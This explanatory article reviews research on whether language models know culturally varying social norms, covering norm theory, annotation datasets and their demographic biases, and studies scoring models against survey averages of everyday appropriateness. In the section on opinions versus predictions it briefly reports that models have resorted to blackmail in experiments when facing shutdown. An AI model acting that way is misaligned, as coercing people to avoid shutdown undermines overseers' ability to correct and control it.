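# How well language models recognize and apply social norms that vary between cultures

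## What is a social norm, and what would it mean for a model to know one?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, trained on a vast body of writing to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People in many countries use them to draft a request to a boss, plan a dinner for guests or ask whether they were rude to a neighbour. A good answer often depends on where the person lives, because societies differ over what is polite, acceptable or wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how well the models handle these differences, and the results depend a good deal on how each researcher defines "handling" them.

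A social norm is a shared, mostly unwritten expectation in a group about which behaviour is appropriate in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares norms to a grammar. Norms separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour, as a grammar does with sentences, and nobody designed either.

### What sets norms apart

Laws are the easiest to tell from social norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) that a state sets out a law in explicit words and specifies whom it binds and what the penalty is. A social norm has no author and no clear starting date. People enforce it informally, rewarding those who follow it with praise and status and punishing those who break it with gossip, ridicule or shunning.

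A personal preference or habit is not a social norm, even when everyone shares it. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would do so whatever they expected of others. Moral convictions also hold regardless of what others do. Bicchieri illustrates this with the excuse "everyone else did it", which is a fair defence for someone who skipped dues that nobody pays, but not for a soldier who murdered prisoners. She concedes that the border between moral and social norms is open to debate.

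Studies of language models most often blur the definition of a social norm by including broad values. Cleanliness and respect for elders are values, but a dinner guest can't work out from either which hand to eat with. Two societies can value cleanliness equally and have quite different table manners. So a model could match a country's answers to a survey question such as "How important is God in your life?" and still give bad advice about table manners there.

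Bicchieri defines a social norm using two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough people in the relevant group follow the rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough of them think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. A social norm exists when people prefer to follow the rule on condition that they hold both beliefs. If the empirical expectation alone is enough, she calls the rule a convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate. Breaking a convention mostly harms the person who breaks it, while breaking a norm harms others, who may retaliate. Sets of test questions about etiquette tend to mix the two, and researchers in this field usually use "norm" for both.

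Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, so they can be wrong. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members privately dislike a rule, see everyone else obeying it, conclude that the others approve, and obey it too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The norm still governs what people do, yet a survey of private opinions would suggest that it hardly exists. "Do you think this is acceptable?" and "Do people here think this is acceptable?" are therefore different questions, and a model can get one right and the other wrong.

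### The same behaviour in different places

Whether it is acceptable to kiss an acquaintance on the cheek depends on the place, the people and the occasion. In Italy a hug and a kiss on each cheek is an ordinary greeting, according to *Psychology of the Embrace*, while Germans shake hands and the proper Japanese greeting is a bow without touching. Within Latin Europe, according to *The evolutionary origin of human kissing*, a man and a woman may exchange two kisses while two men shake hands, unless the men are close kin or the occasion is something like a funeral. In professional settings, people may skip the kisses.

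Does the place matter more, or the occasion? The best evidence comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, carried out with 25,422 participants in 90 societies. They combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing in a restaurant or singing in a library. Participants rated a random selection of them from 1, extremely inappropriate, to 6, extremely appropriate, and the researchers took a society's average rating as its norm. Ratings differed far more between situations than between societies. Kissing in a job interview, for instance, strikes people as vulgar more or less everywhere. (The survey has gaps on this very subject: the researchers had to leave the kissing questions out in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.)

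A model that had learned only the common human pattern, and nothing about any particular society, would therefore be roughly right most of the time. Knowing cultural differences means knowing how particular societies depart from that pattern.

In this research, "society" nearly always means a country. Most studies also treat a country as a single culture, largely because surveys and test questions are sorted by country. This is open to objection because norms also differ within countries. For example, *Can Population-Level Laterality Stem from Social Pressures?* recorded greetings in ten French cities and found that two kisses were standard in nine of them, while most pairs in Montpellier exchanged three.

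### How a model could pick up norms

A language model can learn social norms from ordinary text. In the first and longest stage of training, developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next word of existing text. Suppose a story has a boy reaching for the bread with his left hand while his grandmother watches. A model that has learned what such a grandmother would object to can more easily predict her next remark. Etiquette guides state norms outright, while novels, advice columns and online arguments show them through people's reactions. Developers then train the model further on human feedback, adjusting it towards the answers that people prefer or rate highly. This feedback reflects what the raters, and whoever wrote their instructions, consider polite or offensive. The later training probably adds few facts about table manners in Hyderabad, but it can greatly change which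 manners the model follows by default.

Some norms may never appear in the text. Bicchieri describes norms as rules that people learn through repeated encounters and then follow automatically. People have little reason to write down what everyone around them already does. They write about a rule when somebody breaks it or when an outsider needs to know it. The Indian rule against eating with the left hand is well documented because outsiders need to know it. It is explained in English in travel advice (Rough Guides' *Customs and etiquette in India*) and in USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Use And Misuse Of The Left Hand In India*, where a young man from Hyderabad explains it to his roommate in Los Angeles. A rule that villagers enforce only on one another, in a language with little presence online, could leave almost no written trace.

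The imbalance in the training text may be large. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) tested six models built for Indian users and found them no closer to Indian norms than general-purpose models. They suspect the training data is the cause, because Western internet users wrote most of the web text used to train such models, and the developers of several of the Indian models machine-translated their later training examples from English. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

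### Recognizing, applying, defaulting and having standing

To say that a model "knows" a norm can mean that it recognizes the norm, correctly reporting what a named group considers acceptable. It can also mean that the model applies the norm, judging or acting in a particular case as the norm requires, or that it expresses the norm by default when the prompt names no culture. Some talk of models as authorities on culture also assumes that a model has the standing to tell a group what its norms are. Studies often fail to distinguish these meanings, but the norm against eating with the left hand in India shows how they differ.

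A model recognizes a norm if it can correctly report that people hold it, which it can do by repeating a guidebook. For example, if a user asks whether people in India mind when a guest eats with the left hand, the model should answer that many do. They mind because, as Scroope explains in *Indian Culture*, an online etiquette guide, people often eat with their fingers and generally use the left hand to wash themselves. A better answer would add Scroope's caution that each of India's communities has its own understanding of respectful behaviour.

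Applying a norm takes another step. Agarwal and colleagues used a story from NormAd, a collection of short etiquette scenarios, in which Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "neither" when asked whether this was socially acceptable. One version mentions only that the dinner takes place in India. Another adds that people there respect hygiene in dining. The most explicit version drops the country and states the rule itself, that people in this culture avoid eating with the left hand. Comparing a model's answers across the versions helps show why it fails. A model that fails even when given the rule cannot apply it. If it fails only when given just the country, it more likely never retrieved the rule.

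Real dinners are harder to judge than the story. Indians usually make allowances for foreigners, according to Rough Guides, and the story leaves open whether Sarah is one. Scroope notes that passing an object with both hands is fine, but passing it with the left alone is not. A model that condemns every use of the left hand has recognized the norm but applied it badly.

Now take India out of the story, so that the friend could live anywhere. A model that finds nothing wrong with Sarah's behaviour is following the norms of places where the choice of hand doesn't matter. One that objects is following a norm like India's, and "it depends where they are" commits the model to neither. None of these answers reveals whether the model would have recognized the Indian norm if asked. An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how wide the gap can be, although it concerned foods and celebrities and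 not norms. They had Sarvam-M, a model built for India, suggest text to Indian participants who were writing short essays. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of its first suggestions were non-Indian, with pizza and Oprah Winfrey among them. After the researchers added an instruction saying that the user was Indian, all of its first suggestions were Indian. The model had the names available the whole time and did not reach for them by default. (Its descriptions stayed generic and touristy even then.)

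Standing differs from the other three because no test score confers it. Even if a model recognizes the left-hand rule, applies it with tact and never assumes the wrong country, it isn't obvious that it may tell a family in Hyderabad how to eat. A grandmother who corrects a child at the table is one of the people whose expectations make the norm what it is. If Bicchieri is right that norms exist only through such shared beliefs, an outsider can describe the norm perfectly without having any part in setting it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that communities should hold authority over how others define, interpret and use their cultural knowledge. Whether a highly accurate model could ever earn some of that authority is partly a question of fairness and legitimacy.

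### Two ways to score a model

Recognition is the easiest of these to measure. A researcher asks the model to estimate how people in a given society would rate a list of behaviours, then compares its estimates with survey averages. Two measures of agreement are common in this literature, and they can give conflicting results. The figures below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 6.

| Behaviour | Survey average | Model A | Model B |
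|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in a park | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reading a newspaper at work | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Eating on a bus | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Singing in a library | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Mean absolute error is how far off the estimates are on average, whether too high or too low, so a perfect score is 0. Both models' estimates are off by one point on every line, so both have a mean absolute error of 1.

Correlation measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the survey averages. It runs from 1, when the two rise together in a perfect straight line, through 0, when they have no straight-line relation, to −1, when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Model A is too strict about every behaviour by the same amount, which doesn't affect correlation, so it scores 1. A model would also score 1 if it squeezed all its estimates towards the middle of the scale but kept their relative spacing.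 Model B swaps neighbouring behaviours and scores 0.6. Across their 150 scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between how common people think a behaviour is and how appropriate people rate it, which is strong but leaves room for exceptions.

The result also depends on whether the researcher compares several behaviours in one society, as in the table, or one behaviour across societies. Suppose the survey averages for kissing in a park are 3.3, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.7 in four countries, and a model estimates 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. Its mean absolute error is only 0.25, which looks excellent, but its correlation is about −0.95 because it ranks the countries in the wrong order, with the strictest as the most relaxed. Since everyday norms vary much more between situations than between countries, a model could do very well at comparing behaviours within a society and still fail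 at comparing countries.

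## Whose norms do the datasets record?

To test whether a model knows a norm, a researcher needs a question and a correct answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements on scenarios researchers chose. A high score therefore means that the model agrees with particular people, who differ between datasets. Very often they are American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, usually through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

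### Rules of thumb

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first large collections of social norms. It draws on 104,000 one-sentence situations, most of them from the advice column Dear Abby and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The rest came from short stories about everyday life. A crowd worker read each situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, phrased as if for a five-year-old. This produced 292,000 rules, each pairing a judgement with an action, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am."

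The rules for a single situation can conflict. When a poster wanted to uninvite a friend from a wedding, one rule was that whoever pays for a celebration may choose the guests, and another was that withdrawing an invitation is tacky. Such conflicts are fairly rare in the data. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) used the situations from the second Reddit forum and reports that most had rules supporting only one side, so the researchers had to add the opposing rules themselves.

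Workers then labelled the rules, usually ones that other workers had written. The labels include how good or bad the action is, on five steps from "very bad" to "very good"; how much cultural pressure people feel about it; and what portion of people probably agree with the rule, in five bands from under 1% to over 90%. When rating how good or bad an action was, workers had to record the judgement that the rule expressed, even if they thought it was wrong. They could show disagreement only by guessing that few people would agree.

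Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. Forbes and colleagues state that the dataset is limited to English-speaking cultures in North America, and they cite a kiss on the cheek as a greeting whose acceptability varies drastically elsewhere.

The rules themselves include no such warning. The instructions required each rule to make sense without the situation behind it, but did not require it to name a place. One of the sample answers in the instructions is that it's usually fine not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores. This is sensible advice in the United States, but in Japan, where hardly anyone tips, the question would barely come up. Nothing in the sentence shows that it comes from a country where people have strong views on tipping. Training on thousands of such sentences would give a model little basis for treating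 them as American.

### Pooled judgements

The Commonsense Norm Bank is much larger, with about 1.7 million judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues compiled it from existing datasets to train Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025).

The dataset's size overstates how many people's opinions it records. About 1.5 million of the entries come from Social Chemistry 101, and so from the same 137 workers. That is roughly five entries for every rule they wrote, because Jiang and colleagues used software to generate variations. It turned actions into questions, attached them to situations and varied the punctuation. It also reversed judgements. For example, from the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, it made the statement that doing so is rude, with "no, it is kind" as the correct answer.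 These variations probably help a model cope with odd wording.

Less is known about the people who produced the rest. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), all that is known about the annotators of some source datasets is that they worked on Mechanical Turk. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first version of the project, objected that its developers had called it diverse without giving evidence of the workers' ages, genders or backgrounds. The 2025 paper accepts this criticism and describes the annotators as mainly educated, white crowd workers in the US.

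Pooling also made the labels coarser. Some Norm Bank items are yes-or-no questions about whether a statement is right. Others call for a verdict on an action, and for these Jiang and colleagues reduced the five-step scale of Social Chemistry 101 to three steps. They often merged two of the three when they scored models for accuracy. The table follows some of the examples that Forbes and colleagues gave their workers.

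| Action | Social Chemistry 101 | Norm Bank | Two-way scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slashing tyres | Very bad | Negative | Negative |
| Littering | Bad | Negative | Negative |
| Showing up to work on time | Expected / OK | Discretionary | Positive |
| Driving a friend to the airport | Good | Positive | Positive |
| Buying groceries for a struggling neighbour | Very good | Positive | Positive |

Under the two-way scoring, a model that rates littering as harshly as slashing tyres gets full marks. This may do little harm if the aim is to catch a model that approves of slashing tyres. But it is a serious problem for comparing cultures, because societies often disapprove of the same act to different degrees. In the previous section, the invented survey averages for kissing in a park ran from 3.3 down to 2.7 on a scale of 1 to 6. All four fall on the disapproving side of the midpoint, so a yes/no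 label would be the same for all four countries.

The Norm Bank dates from the early days of this research, but researchers can still request it through a form that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues host alongside their code.

### Norms tied to roles and settings

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) records how norms depend on circumstances, such as whether a person drinking coffee in a café is a customer or the barista on shift. Despite the name, it is a separate project from the Norm Bank. Workers are usually shown a situation and asked for a rule. The NormBank researchers instead gave them a behaviour and a setting, and asked for conditions under which the behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". For spitting at a dentist's office, one answer was that it is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is still checking in. The collection holds about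 155,000 such norms.

Bicchieri distinguishes what people should do from what they usually do, but the labels combine the two. "Expected" covers both behaviour that duty requires and behaviour that is simply very likely, and "unexpected" covers both taboo and merely rare behaviour. A patient who hums in the waiting room and one who lights a cigarette there might get the same label, though only the smoker is likely to be told off.

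Workers could choose country as a condition, but this does not fully solve the problem of American rules without a label. The workers were all English speakers living in the United States in 2022, so the entries about other countries mostly record what people in America believe about them. Ziems and colleagues describe one annotator, probably familiar with a Cambodian New Year tradition, who marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians on that day. Another marked it as unexpected. A majority vote among American workers could easily have labelled the practice unexpected, and a model that gave the correct answer would then have lost a point.

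Ziems and colleagues also had other people check a sample of the finished norms. These evaluators judged only 55% of the human-written situations correct, compared with 61% of those from the best version of GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 produced more typical cases, while they had encouraged the workers to be inventive. If so, checking answers by whether other people agree with them favours obvious answers, and unfamiliar customs will tend to fail.

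### Etiquette guides, conversations and posts

Researchers who wanted norms from outside North America mostly turned to existing text. *EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023) collected statements about etiquette from five regions and proposed a task in which a model judges whether a piece of etiquette suits a region. The collection has about 36,000 norms on dining and festivals, visits, travel and business, according to *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024), which used it to test four later models. Dwivedi, Singh and Modi published a successor, *EtiCor++*, in 2025.

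EtiCor at least labels each norm with a region, but the regions are very large. India is one region, and the Middle East and Africa together are another, so customs from Morocco and Mozambique would carry the same label. Even India is too large for many purposes. Scroope stresses in an etiquette guide how much India's communities differ, and advises unsure visitors to ask an Indian acquaintance or watch what people nearby do. A test question with one correct answer per region doesn't allow for that advice.

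Using an etiquette guide also changes who decides which answer is correct. The stories in NormAd cover 75 countries and come from the Cultural Atlas, the same online guide that carries Scroope's page. Their correct answers rest on the work of an editor who has researched the country and is writing for outsiders. The editor's account may well be more accurate than a poll of crowd workers in another country, but it favours the rules that visitors ask about and plays down disagreements among the people who live there.

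Conversations and online posts might show norms that no guide mentions. NormSage, which Fung and colleagues published in 2022, uses a language model to extract norms from dialogue. Ziems and colleagues note that the system automatically verifies its own findings. That makes it cheap to run on new material, but it also means that a language model partly determines which answers count as correct. If another model trained on similar text scores well against the extracted norms, the reason may be that both models make the same mistakes.

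CultureBank, which Shi and colleagues released in 2024, contains about 12,000 descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit, drawn from people's posts about their own experiences. Each entry records the group, the situation, the behaviour and how far the posters agreed. Including the level of agreement is an improvement on recording a single verdict. But the posters are an unusual sample. People tend to post about a custom when it surprises them, so travellers and migrants probably supply more of the material than people who have never had reason to notice the custom.

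### Surveys of many countries

All of these collections start with a norm and attach a verdict to it. In an opinion survey, interviewers instead ask the same question of a sample of people chosen to represent each country, and the sample's responses serve as the correct answer.

The World Values Survey is the best-known source of this type. Social scientists have run it in waves since 1981, typically with a thousand or more adults per country. Most of its questions concern broad values, but in one set respondents rate whether particular actions, such as avoiding a fare on public transport, can be justified, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a shorter survey on morality in 40 countries in 2013. It covered eight subjects, including divorce, gambling and drinking alcohol, and respondents could call each one morally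 acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

These surveys solve the worst problem of the crowd-worker datasets because Nigeria's data comes from Nigerians. They also preserve degree and disagreement if researchers use the full spread of answers. Many researchers want one number per country, however, and averaging loses that information. Suppose a researcher scores "acceptable" as 1, "unacceptable" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0. A country split evenly over gambling then averages 0, and so does a country where nobody thinks gambling is a moral question, although the difference would matter to a visitor.

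Both surveys also ask only what respondents themselves believe, so pluralistic ignorance can cause them to miss a norm, and they mostly cover matters of public controversy. Pew's list doesn't include singing in a library, for example, and the GSEN fills this kind of gap.

### Fifty workers on one rule

Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, which makes it possible to measure the disagreement that a single label would hide. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, obtained demographic details of the 100 workers involved. All lived in the United States. Eighty-three were white, 62 had a bachelor's degree, 64 had no children and only 11 were 50 or older.

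Galarnyk and colleagues examined workers' ratings of what portion of people probably agree with a rule. They measured the consistency of these ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The ratings scored −0.032. Taken literally, this means two workers rating the same rule came no closer to each other than two workers rating different rules.

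That is hard to believe, because the list includes both "It is good to be patient" and "It's okay to have an abortion". Most people surely thought some of the 400 rules were more popular than others, so I would expect the figure to be at least weakly positive.

The exact number is therefore somewhat uncertain, but wide disagreement is plausible because workers were guessing at other people's opinions. Galarnyk and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate how many others share their views. Two workers could also both approve of a rule but disagree about how popular it is. This kind of disagreement matters a great deal in Bicchieri's account of norms.

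The workers' backgrounds made some difference. Forbes and colleagues analysed the same 400 rules and found that women, city dwellers, workers with more education and those in states that lean Democratic tended to assume that more people would agree with a rule. The effects were small, with no coefficient much above 0.1, so a more balanced group of Americans might have produced similar labels. The analysis can't show what people in other countries would have answered.

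Galarnyk and colleagues also asked 11 language models the question and compared their replies with the most common answer in each demographic group. Every model's replies were closest to those of an age group under 40, of people who had never married and of people without children. The researchers conclude that models lean towards younger and wealthier adults. The evidence is more consistent for age than for wealth. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, a group of about 15 workers, while the other three were closest to the lowest earners.

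The workers' answers date from between November 2019 and May 2020 and the models' date from August 2024, which complicates the comparison. Opinion on one of the 400 rules, "It's good to work at home", may have changed while the workers were still labelling.

Using the most common answer as the label also hides disagreement. If 26 of 50 workers choose one option and 24 choose another, the label is the same as if the vote had been unanimous, and a model that sides with the 24 is marked wrong. Researchers can still check the split for these 400 rules, but most of the other rules in Social Chemistry 101 had a single annotator, so nobody knows whether a second worker would have agreed.

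## How well do models estimate the everyday norms of one society?

An average of many people's ratings is a sounder target than one annotator's label. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested models against such averages for the United States and concluded that the models predict American norms more accurately than nearly any single American. The models estimated the averages well, but the comparison with people is harder to interpret.

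### The 555 scenarios

The ratings came from an earlier survey, whose organisers paired 37 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and spitting, with 15 situations, such as a bar, a church and a job interview. That makes 555 scenarios and, as it happens, 555 Americans took part. The organisers recruited them in January 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and aimed for a balance of ages, genders, education levels and political views. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0, extremely inappropriate, to 9, extremely appropriate. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario. (Fifty ratings from each of 555 people would make 50 per scenario, so some are presumably missing.)

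The researchers then told each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario on this scale. The model had to estimate their average rating to two decimal places, without comment. It answered five times for each scenario, and the researchers averaged the answers.

The first model tested, in May 2025, was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the survey averages, a correlation of about 0.94, and had a mean absolute error of 0.68 points. Some of that error comes from the survey itself. A typical survey average had a standard error of 0.32, so even exact estimates of the population averages would have missed the survey's figures by about a quarter of a point on average.

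Strimling and colleagues measured how far GPT-4.5's estimates and each participant's own ratings lay from the group averages. GPT-4.5 was closer to the averages than all 555 participants. Because people could answer only in whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it was still closer than 553 of them. Some people may have drawn harder scenarios than others, so the researchers also compared each person with the model on only the scenarios that person had rated, which barely changed the result.

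In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models.

| Model | Mean absolute error | People outperformed | People outperformed after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract gives an unrounded figure for GPT-4.5 but rounded figures for the other three models, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look bigger than it was.

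GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91% against 89%) but had a larger mean absolute error. It was slightly better at judging which scenarios were more acceptable than others, but its ratings were further from the human ones on average. Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82%, the least of the four models, and its answers clustered at a few values. Two neighbouring clusters were at 4.25 and 6.75, so if Americans rated a scenario 5.5, either answer would be 1.25 points off.

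Strimling and colleagues take the results as evidence that a system can learn social norms from language alone, without a body or a social life. They are probably mostly right, but developers also train such models on people's reactions to their answers, which somewhat resembles the way people correct each other's behavior. The study can't separate the effects of these two kinds of training. It also covers only one country, which English text describes unusually well. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that models' errors tend to be somewhat larger for less developed societies.

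### Where the estimates went wrong

Strimling and colleagues listed the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 erred most, along with the other models' errors on them. Six of the ten appear below. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less acceptable than Americans did.

| Scenario | Survey average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
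| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |

GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, which the newer models judged much more accurately. GPT-4.5 may have treated the scene as odd because people are usually alone in their rooms, while participants may have pictured a friend at the door.

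The researchers suggest that participants took reading in church to mean reading hymns and scripture, while three of the models treated it as a private activity that disturbs the service. They suspect that films and novels make kissing in cinemas seem more welcome than it is to people sitting nearby. They add that mumbling, though it sounds bad in general, is the considerate way to talk during a film.

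The paper calls these explanations speculative, and also suggests that such errors may mark the limits of what a system can learn from text. The table gives some reason to doubt the second suggestion. GPT-5 rated reading in class almost exactly as Americans did, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about five points too low. If one model trained largely on text gets a scenario right, text can't be what prevents the others from doing so. Some of the errors may also come from the wording. A model that rates "reading in church" too harshly might accurately rate "reading a psalm aloud in church", in which case it had learned the norm but misinterpreted the vague phrase.

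Although the newer models did not repeat GPT-4.5's worst error, all four models tended to make similar errors. Across the full list of ten scenarios, 24 of the newer models' 30 errors were in the same direction as GPT-4.5's. That list is biased because the scenarios were selected based on GPT-4.5's mistakes. A better test uses all 555 scenarios, where the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

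Noise in the survey inflates these correlations slightly. If the 40 people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually lenient, every model will seem too strict about it. Given the standard errors, this could account for a correlation of about 0.1, so most of the similarity must come from the models.

### Opinions compared with predictions

Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, praised the study but called the game rigged in favour of humans, because the right answers are by definition what humans typically say. That is true of humans as a group, but each participant competed alone and was at a disadvantage, because the models were asked to predict an average, while participants were asked only how appropriate they found the behaviour. Nobody told them that answers closer to everyone else's would count as better.

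Suppose Americans' ratings of a scenario average 6, with a standard deviation of 2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, individual ratings differ from that average by a mean of about 1.6 points (0.8 standard deviations). A model that guesses 7 is off by 1 point, so it is closer to the average than about 62% of people's ratings.

If this comparison is repeated over 50 scenarios, and people are sometimes near the average and sometimes far from it, nearly everyone ends up with a mean error close to 1.6. A model that is off by 1 point every time then beats practically all of them. But the survey asked people for their own opinions, and every one of them might have known that the average was 6, so the model's lower error doesn't show that it understands the norms better than they do.

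The example is close to the real data, where a standard error of 0.32 with 40 raters implies a standard deviation of about 2 (0.32 × √40), and all four models had mean errors below 1. Real people vary more than those in the example, since some are strict or lenient about everything. Even so, any reasonably good estimate of the averages would have outscored most participants, so "better than 98% of people" is much weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

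Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but defend the comparison. They argue that people who rate how appropriate something is mainly report what they take the shared standard to be, so each rating is already an estimate of the norm. This argument has some merit, since someone who enjoys belching can still rate it as inappropriate at a job interview. But the research they cite in support includes work on pluralistic ignorance, which shows that people think about others' opinions but also that their own judgements can differ from their estimates of the group's.

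The details of such comparisons can change whether models or people do better. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared panels of five models with human raters on three scoring rubrics. When the panel was compared with the average of three people, and one person with a single colleague, the panel seemed to match the human consensus better on all three rubrics. When both were compared with the same two-person average, the person did better on the subjective rubrics. Strimling and colleagues avoided that mistake by using the same averages for models and people, but their comparison had a mismatch in the question.

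Researchers can separate personal choice from the judgement of a norm by asking people about both. *Whose Norms?* asked participants from five countries what they would personally do in a situation and what most people would consider appropriate, but it did not use the 555 scenarios.

### When people predict the average too

In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues gave 320 people and six models the same task of estimating how Americans had rated the 555 scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person.

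People often gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though the researchers had asked them to estimate the population average. An average of 9 is possible only if every participant gives the top rating, which almost never happens even for harmless behaviour. An answer of 9 for talking in a park is therefore almost certainly too high.

This deals with the main objection to the first study by showing that the models' advantage does not depend on comparing their predictions with other people's opinions. But the result is more modest, because doing better than the average person is much easier than doing better than nearly everyone.

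The gap also partly reflects skill at predicting averages. If the true averages are 7 for acceptable behaviours and 2 for unacceptable ones, a person who answers 9 and 0 is off by two points each time. She scores far worse than any of the models in the first study, even though she can tell which behaviours are acceptable. Mean absolute error therefore can't be used to distinguish people who misunderstand the norms from people who are only poor at predicting survey results. A test in which people and models only had to choose which of two behaviours Americans find more acceptable would depend less on skill at predicting averages.

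Averages also don't show how much people disagree. The largest standard error in the original survey was 0.53. If about 40 people rated that scenario, their ratings had a standard deviation above 3, slightly more than if everyone had picked a number at random. A model could predict their average perfectly without recognizing that Americans have no shared norm on the matter. The first study did not test whether models can identify which scenarios divide people.

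Neither study shows that models will behave as the norms require, a point Haggstrom stresses. Models have resorted to blackmail in experiments when they faced being shut down, and he has little doubt that they knew people would disapprove.

### Why similar errors matter

The follow-up study found that a model's errors were similar from one run to the next and also similar to other models' errors, so averaging several models' estimates improved accuracy only slightly. Individual people made much larger errors, but each person erred differently, so their errors partly cancelled and averaging greatly improved accuracy.

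The correlations from the first study show why. Suppose several estimates have errors of the same typical size, and any two sets of errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of an average of n estimates is then √(r + (1 − r)/n) times that of a single one. The six correlations between pairs of models in the first study average about 0.49. At that level, combining four models reduces the error by 21%, and adding more models can never reduce it by more than 30%. With unrelated errors, four estimates would halve the error and a hundred would reduce it by 90%. (People share some misconceptions too, so a real crowd would improve more slowly.)

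In the follow-up, combinations of people and models did substantially better than either alone. People and models make different errors, so each corrects some of the other's. This benefit seems to extend beyond social norms. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that simply averaging several models could worsen ethnic and gender biases, while mixed groups of people and models reduced them. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, groups of physicians and models outperformed physicians alone and models alone.

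About 1.9% of ChatGPT messages seek personal advice or help with decisions involving other people, according to *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. That is a small share, but the total number of messages is very large. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't first consult a varied group of people. Bad advice from friends varies, because some friends are too strict and others too lenient. When people all ask the same few models, an error pushes them in the same direction, and a second model will often seem to confirm it.

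All four models in the first study were too permissive about drinking water at a job interview, an error that would do little harm. Errors about how people react when someone breaks a norm could matter more. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict such reactions. They used 450 situations in which somebody breaks a norm and put the same 16 questions to people and to six models, according to a Hungarian news report, Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t, de egyelőre még az emberi viselkedés alapvető mintázatait* (2026). All six models predicted disapproval, confrontation, gossip and avoidance more often than people did. The difference was especially clear where people expected onlookers to do nothing.

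Suppose a woman wants to skip a costly family ceremony that most of her relatives privately find tiresome. She asks a chatbot how they would react, and it predicts that they would gossip and treat her coldly, so she goes. Her cousins ask other chatbots, get the same answer and go too. Each sees the others attend and concludes that the family cares about the ceremony. This is pluralistic ignorance again, and an error shared by the models would have helped sustain it. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, but a shared error could mislead many more families at once than one misinformed relative could.

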